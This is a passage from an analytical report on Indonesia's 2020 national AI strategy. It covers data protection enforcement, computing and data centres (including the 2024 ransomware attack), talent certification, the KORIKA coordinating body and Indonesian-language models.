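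Government Regulation 33 of 2026, issued four years after the Personal Data Protection Law (UU PDP), allows fines of up to 2 percent of annual revenue, according to Untari (2026) in *Langgar UU PDP, Perusahaan Bisa Kena Denda hingga 2 Persen Pendapatan*. The amount depends on factors such as the harm, the duration, the number of people affected and the company's cooperation, and it can be zero. For an AI company, the law's other sanctions may be worse than a fine, because they include suspending its data processing and deleting the data.

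Enforcement still depends on the president approving a supervisory agency, according to Juwita's *New data rules could unlock cross-border data flows* (2026). Officials began drafting the regulation for the agency in late 2022, and the president formally allowed them to proceed in March 2025. Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026) reports that the final draft was with the president by 4 November 2026. The chamber of commerce launched an association of data protection officers in November to prepare for stricter enforcement expected in early 2027, according to Wibowo's *Kadin Luncurkan Asosiasi DPO Indonesia, Perkuat Proteksi Data Pribadi Dunia Usaha* (2026).

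Until the agency starts work, Komdigi supervises data protection. It also promotes AI and can demand companies' data. The deputy minister, Nezar Patria, has said the agency will not operate under Komdigi, according to Liputan6.com's *Pemerintah Siapkan Lembaga Independen Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2026). That removes one conflict of interest, but under the 2022 law the agency answers to the president, who also heads the ministries it would have to investigate.

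### Shared computing and foreign clouds

Training AI models takes graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. BPPT published a table of the computing capacity of "several universities" in 2020, which also includes state research bodies. These are its main entries:

| Institution | Ordinary processor cores | GPU cores |
|---|---|---|
| Bandung Institute of Technology (ITB) | 2,712 | None listed |
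| Indonesian Institute of Sciences (LIPI) | 2,648 | 35,840 |
| BPPT, two sites | 880 | 7,168 |
| University of Indonesia | 240 | 91,392 |
| Gadjah Mada University | 220 | 61,440 |

A single GPU has thousands of cores, so Gadjah Mada's figure matches only twelve of Nvidia's V100 chips. By comparison, Microsoft announced a machine with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI in May 2020. Some of the University of Indonesia's capacity came from industry. According to Asia Society, the university and the online marketplace Tokopedia launched an Nvidia DGX-1, a machine with eight GPUs, in 2019.

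To extend this capacity, BPPT proposed that data centre owners form a council to agree on rules for sharing and that universities get computing laboratories. It also proposed that the research ministry study systems such as Rendertoken, in which people rent out idle GPUs, including those in home computers. Such systems suit small jobs that can run separately, but home connections are too slow for large models, which need processors to exchange results constantly. Most hospitals would also be reluctant to have X-rays processed on strangers' computers.

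The largest proposal was an Indonesian National Artificial Intelligence Supercomputer Center, which would serve researchers, companies and government agencies. BPPT wanted to build it in stages and adapt it to an archipelago, but the chapter gives no size, budget or opening date. It includes a chart from OpenAI in which the computing used for the largest training runs doubles every 3.4 months, or grows more than elevenfold in a year. At anything near that pace, a centre without money for regular upgrades would soon have been out of date, although few Indonesian developers needed to keep up with the largest runs in the world.

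Foreign cloud companies could supply computing sooner, and several were already building in Indonesia. BPPT called them a double-edged sword because they offer mature AI services that businesses can easily adopt, but Indonesian data would flow to them. BPPT wanted guidelines and a code of ethics for using public clouds. The chapter also cites a 2012 regulation that required data centres for public services to be in Indonesia, but Regulation 71 had already replaced it in 2019 and lets most private operators store data abroad. Keeping data in Indonesia would not fully protect it, because a foreign company running a data centre near Jakarta may still have to obey the courts of its home country. The One Data Indonesia Law deals with this risk better, at least for closed data, because it covers access from abroad as well as transfers.

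Stranas KA's concern about dependence extends beyond cloud services. It calls for a study of how Indonesia's network could survive a boycott by ICANN, the US-based organisation that coordinates internet addresses and domain names. It names China and North Korea as the only countries with independent networks. China is a poor model for independence, however, because its heavily filtered internet uses the same global address system.

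### Data centres after the 2024 attack

The government has tried to replace scattered server rooms with national data centres. On 20 June 2024, attackers used ransomware to lock data at a temporary national data centre in Surabaya and demanded $8 million to unlock it. The attack disrupted more than 200 agencies and caused long queues at airport immigration desks. The government refused to pay, and about two weeks later the attackers released a decryption key for free. The head of the cyber security agency told parliament that 98 percent of the data in the centre had no backup. Backup had been optional for agencies using the centre.

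This kind of failure is a risk for BPPT's design too. Even if agencies keep separate databases, a single attack can stop them all if they run in one building. BPPT asked for resilient storage but did not include backup among the ten functions it listed for the shared data platform. According to Anugrahadi, the One Data Indonesia Law has the cyber security agency set security standards, and it requires audits and a report of any incident within 24 hours. Quick reporting helps contain an attack, but agencies need a separate copy to restore lost data.

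The 2025 white paper addresses the same needs as the 2020 strategy. GovInsider reports that it proposes high-performance computing, GPUs and similar AI chips, and a national cloud in "sovereign" data centres. Public-private partnerships would build greener data centres. Danantara, Indonesia's new sovereign wealth fund, would lead the financing, and data and computing infrastructure would be among the first areas to be funded. This improves on BPPT's supercomputer proposal, which had no funder. GovInsider gives numerical targets for talent but none for computing capacity or open datasets, so it will be hard to judge whether the government has built enough.

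In October 2026, Komdigi put infrastructure mapping on its digital sovereignty agenda, according to BeritaSatu's *4 Agenda Kemenkomdigi Perkuat Kedaulatan Digital Indonesia* (2026). Six years earlier, BPPT had asked for a map of how the country's public and private systems connect.

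## Talent and industrial research: training, certification and collaboration

The talent and research chapters of Stranas KA both rely on the quadruple helix and call for an organisation to coordinate it. That organisation, KORIKA, now exists and is the clearest result of the strategy. Most of Indonesia's AI courses, school lessons and language models began for other reasons.

### Workers, researchers and entrepreneurs

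BPPT sorts AI talent by what people create. Workers develop products, researchers invent new ones, and entrepreneurs start new industries. At a company that makes software to recognise crop diseases, a worker might adapt the program to a new crop, a researcher might find a more accurate method, and an entrepreneur would have founded the company. The talent supply also includes Indonesians living abroad.

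Teachers have no category of their own, and the talent chapter mentions them mainly in a plan for research incentives, although the SWOT analysis had listed a lack of AI lecturers as a weakness. If companies hire the few people who could teach, universities will train fewer workers and researchers later. Pahlevi, Nugroho and colleagues (2026), in *Kajian Strategi Pengembangan Talenta AI di Indonesia*, a study for Komdigi, still list a shortage of qualified teachers among the country's main obstacles, along with courses that do not match industry's needs.

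Stranas KA proposes a study of each kind of talent. The manpower ministry would study workers, the research ministry researchers, and the tourism and creative economy ministry entrepreneurs. Another study would identify the skills employers need. The talent chapter assigns this study to the industry ministry, but the road map at the end of the strategy assigns it to the education and research ministries and does not mention the industry ministry. Each ministry could therefore reasonably expect another to do the work.

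### The path to a certificate and a job

Most of the talent chapter concerns certification. Suppose a computing graduate in Makassar wants to become a machine-learning engineer. Under BPPT's plan, she would go through six stages:

1. The communications ministry and the certification authorities draw up an occupational map, which lists AI jobs and places them on the nine levels of the national qualifications framework. She finds the job she wants and its level.
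2. The same bodies write a national competency standard (SKKNI), which describes the knowledge, skills and attitudes that the job requires.
3. A university or training centre teaches her a course based on the standard.
4. A licensed certification body tests her and gives her a certificate, which she has to renew periodically.
5. The education ministry adds her to a national database of AI talent.
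6. Analysts use the database to direct her to a company that needs her skills.

A certificate could help this graduate if an employer in Jakarta knows little about her university. Training centres would also know what to teach. But AI changes quickly, and a standard from 2020 would have included little about building products on large language models. Employers may also prefer to look at a candidate's previous work, and the strategy gives them no particular reason to ask for a certificate.

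In one of the strategy's "quick wins", projects that should take no more than a year, AI companies would set the criteria for an assessment, and people who passed would go straight into jobs. The numbers of applicants and successful candidates would show how good the supply of talent was. This seems a better test than a general standard because the companies that set it would also have to hire the people who passed.

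The road map has 19 talent programmes for 2020–2024 and six for 2025–2045. The occupational map and the competency standard appear only in the earlier period, so both were due by the end of 2024. The manpower ministry issued a competency standard for data science, as a branch of AI, in 2020. Such standards take months to prepare, so work on it had probably begun before the strategy came out. Pahlevi and colleagues were still proposing a set of competence levels for AI talent in 2026, which suggests the earlier work had not settled the matter.

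### Computational thinking and national character

BPPT wanted schools to teach computational thinking from the primary level. Computational thinking means breaking a problem into steps that a person or computer can follow. For example, pupils might write instructions for sorting books by height and see whether a classmate can follow them. The education ministry would lead this work with help from universities and professional associations.

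Schools have since moved in this direction. The education ministry's 2022 curriculum made informatics, which includes computational thinking, compulsory in junior secondary school. Since the 2025/26 school year, schools have also been able to offer coding and AI as an elective from the fifth grade. The elective fits the strategy, but the push for it came from President Prabowo's government, which took office four years after the strategy's launch, and especially from Vice President Gibran Rakabuming Raka. Schools that already have computers and trained teachers can introduce the elective first, so it could widen the gap between cities and villages.

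More oddly, BPPT wanted the certification scheme to develop nationalism and a national outlook, and put the state agency for Pancasila ideology in charge of this. An examiner can check whether a candidate's model works, but the strategy gives no method for assessing nationalism. A test on Pancasila would mostly show who had memorised the expected answers. The drafters wanted talented people to contribute to national development, and better pay in Indonesia would probably do more to achieve that.

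### Training programmes and the talent gap

Pahlevi and colleagues cover three large training programmes, none of which began because of Stranas KA. The communications ministry started the Digital Talent Scholarship in 2018. Google and several Indonesian technology companies started Bangkit, a course for students, in early 2020. As part of its own expansion in Indonesia, Microsoft launched elevAIte with Komdigi in December 2024, aiming to train a million people.

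The size of Indonesia's AI talent shortage is unclear. Officials often quote a World Bank estimate that the country needs nine million digital workers between 2015 and 2030, or 600,000 a year. The estimate covers digital work in general, so it does not show how many AI specialists the country lacks.

The 2025 white paper sets a target of 100,000 AI talents a year, whereas the 2020 strategy had no figure. How ambitious this is depends on who counts as talent. elevAIte alone could meet the target for ten years if a short online course is enough, but universities would struggle to train that many engineers who can build and test a model. Counting the people who work in AI jobs a year after their training would be more useful than either measure.

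Talent has a firm place in national planning. According to *AI regulation and its Future* (2025), slides from the Jakarta communication institute LSPR, human resources are one of six priorities for digital transformation in the long-term plan to 2045 and one of three pillars in the medium-term plan for 2025–2029. Research and innovation is among the six priorities but not the three pillars.

### KORI-KA and its partners

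In 2020 Nizam, the director general of higher education, said the strategy had two main parts, an ecosystem for learning about AI and an ecosystem for innovation, according to InfoKomputer's *Strategi Indonesia Kembangkan AI Fokus Garap Dua Ekosistem Ini*. The learning part covers teaching material, training data and computing. The innovation part, which the research chapter addresses, should give trained people something to work on.

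BPPT found that universities had weak links with strategic industries, that few companies benefited from tax incentives for research, and that Indonesia had no special programme for AI start-ups. Its answer was KORI-KA, a body to coordinate the quadruple helix. Each partner would have its own part:

| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Government | Sets "grand challenges" and targets, makes policy and regulations, provides funding |
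| Industry | Defines practical problems, supplies data, sets terms and conditions, provides funding |
| Universities | Apply basic research to practical problems, using companies' data and cases |
| Communities | Work with one another and offer solutions |

For example, a bank that wanted to detect card fraud could supply records of past transactions. A university could use them to develop a detection method, and a professional association could help other banks adopt it. The government could pay for part of the work and set rules on the use of customers' data.

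As a governing body, KORI-KA would choose priority programmes, select a centre of excellence for each industry, coordinate supporting policies and supervise the programmes. As an executing body, it would also plan the work, arrange budgets and financing, align separate projects and evaluate the results. It would therefore supervise programmes that it also ran. The strategy's final section partly addresses this overlap by giving oversight to representatives of all four partners and daily work to a separate staff.

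The talent chapter proposes a different organisation, a company-like body led by Indonesians with experience at multinational firms. Government and industry would found it and choose 100 people for it through a national competition. These recruits would study markets and create products, and the income would support universities and start-ups. Universities would gradually take over the research. The final section combines the talent and research proposals into a general call for a quadruple helix organisation, but does not explain what would happen to the 100 recruits.

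The industry ministry backed the strategy. The ministry's director general for metals, machinery and electronics, Taufiek Bawazier, wanted research centres to specialise in particular fields and work together, according to InfoKomputer's *Cara Pemerintah Kembangkan Artificial Intelligence di Sektor Industri*. This resembled BPPT's idea of a centre for each industry. He also wanted the government to align the strategy with two existing plans for industry, so KORI-KA would have had to work with ministries that already had their own priorities.

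### Farming and fisheries

The programme for farming and fisheries shows how much there was to coordinate. BPPT wanted AI to help make Indonesia's food industry a regional powerhouse. In the first stage, robots would plant, harvest, spray crops and sort fish. Models would forecast soil conditions, weather and sea currents and calculate how much fertiliser and pesticide a field needed. Chatbots would answer questions from farmers and fishers. A later stage would add crop processing, forecasts of extreme conditions, and quality tests that do not damage the product.

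Forecasts and chatbots suit Indonesian farming better than robots do. Most farming households work less than half a hectare, too little land to justify buying a robot harvester, but a farmer with a phone could use pest warnings.

Stranas KA proposes starting with rice. A shared platform would combine data from fields, weather stations and satellites to estimate crop health and the timing and size of the harvest. The strategy estimates that this will take six to nine months. It names ten state bodies to carry out the work with universities and companies, but puts none of them in charge.

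A few pages later, Stranas KA proposes another quick win, a system to forecast rice harvests from satellite images. Its group of partners is different and includes the space agency and farmers' communities, though the agriculture ministry is in both groups. The two systems would need much of the same data, and KORI-KA could have been useful simply by merging the systems.

The platform plan also assumes that enough farm data exist and that people mainly lack the means to interpret them in time. That is optimistic, given the conflicting records on farm production that the data chapter describes.

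BRIN has continued research in this field. The New Zealand Embassy in Jakarta reported openings in 2023 for joint research with BRIN on AI for farming and aquaculture. But food security was a national research priority before Stranas KA, so BRIN's interest in the subject is weak evidence of the strategy's influence.

### Targets for 2030 and 2045

The strategy's boldest targets are in its research mission. AI is meant to raise GDP by 10.5 percent in 2030 and 22.5 percent in 2045, and Indonesia is meant to rank in the world's top ten by 2030. The country also aims to reach the top five in farming and fisheries. In the strategy's final section, BPPT mentions a top-five world ranking without limiting it to farming and fisheries, which would be a much harder goal.

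The mission gives no baseline or method for these figures, and the GDP target is ambiguous. It could mean that the economy in 2030 should be 10.5 percent larger than it would have been without AI, or that AI should account for 10.5 percent of the economy's growth. Under the second reading, if GDP grew by 5 percent in a year, AI would contribute about half a percentage point of that growth.

The first reading fits the wording better, but it is hard to check because nobody can observe an Indonesian economy without AI. Economists would have to estimate one, and their assumptions would largely determine the answer. The road map includes regular measurement of AI's effect on GDP only in the table for 2025–2045, so the government had no plan to record the starting point in the strategy's first five years.

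The ranking target has a similar problem because the mission does not name an index, so a future government could choose the most flattering one. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, placed Indonesia around 40th in 2023 and 2024 in its index of how ready governments are to use AI. That is far from the top ten, but the index does not measure mastery of the technology.

### A coordinator without a budget

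KORI-KA was meant to deliver both the GDP and ranking targets while remaining small. According to BPPT, it should be able to run most programmes without government money. It would offer private-sector pay and exist for a fixed period, such as three years, continuing only after an evaluation. The government would give it legitimacy and use public funds mainly to adopt the resulting innovations. BPPT also treated its creation as a quick win, which implies a deadline of about a year.

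There was a good case for this design, since an organisation outside government can recruit quickly and does not disappear when a president reorganises the ministries. KORIKA, whose president is former BPPT head Hammam Riza, has outlasted both the research ministry and BPPT.

But coordination without a budget usually achieves little. Ministries have their own money and plans, and a coordinator that cannot fund them or give them orders has to rely on persuasion. Companies will pay for research they can sell, such as fraud detection, but they have much less reason to pay for the tsunami warning system that BPPT listed as a quick win, because everyone on the coast would benefit whether or not they contributed. Singapore, which BPPT considered the regional leader in AI, committed up to S$150 million over five years to its national programme, AI Singapore, in 2017.

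KORIKA also lacks the powers BPPT had in mind. The strategy never became a presidential regulation, so KORIKA cannot use it to choose research centres for ministries or make them report on their programmes.

KORIKA's leaders emphasise its role in promoting AI and bringing people together. In GovInsider's *How Indonesia’s new national strategy aims to accelerate the growth*, Riza argues that AI will keep improving rapidly because of plentiful data and more powerful computing. The article presents the strategy as a way to keep Indonesia from falling behind. Bringing companies and universities together can be valuable, since a company may not know which university has the right expertise. The benefit is hard to measure, though, because the two might have found each other anyway.

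BPPT's working groups wrote the 2020 strategy, and in their text KORI-KA is still a proposal. Some accounts give KORIKA too much credit, including GovInsider's, which describes the strategy as a framework that KORIKA developed.

Better incentives could partly make up for the missing budget. Since 2019, Indonesian companies have been able to deduct up to 300 percent of the cost of certain research from their taxable income. The drafters wanted more companies to use such tax breaks, and also proposed incentives for AI researchers and for companies that work with universities. Pahlevi and colleagues still list low research spending by government and business among Indonesia's difficulties. The National University of Singapore's *AI Talent The Future of Work Jakarta Roundtable* (2026) calls for more coherent incentives for people to share knowledge and take responsible risks.

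### Indonesian-language models

Language models are among Indonesia's most visible AI achievements since 2020, but researchers had started on them before Stranas KA came out. The models fit the strategy's goal of products that reflect the country's diversity. In September 2020, a month after the strategy's launch, a group from universities and companies including Gojek published IndoNLU, a set of twelve language tasks, together with IndoBERT, a model trained on about four billion words of Indonesian text. Group member Ayu Purwarianti of the Bandung Institute of Technology had also helped write the strategy's talent chapter. Stranas KA and IndoNLU therefore came partly from the same research community, but neither caused the other.

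In 2023 KORIKA took a more direct role, joining BRIN, AI Singapore and private companies in a project to develop a large language model for Indonesian. This is close to the collaboration BPPT had imagined, with a state research body, industry and a coordinator working on one product.

The telecoms company Indosat and the technology group GoTo released Sahabat-AI, the best-known Indonesian model family, in November 2024. The models support Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese, and the companies made them free to download. Indosat and GoTo built on models from AI Singapore, which had in turn adapted models from Google and Meta. This saved the companies the cost of training from scratch and gave Indonesian developers a useful tool sooner. But this approach falls short of the technological independence that BPPT wanted, because the most expensive part of the training took place abroad.
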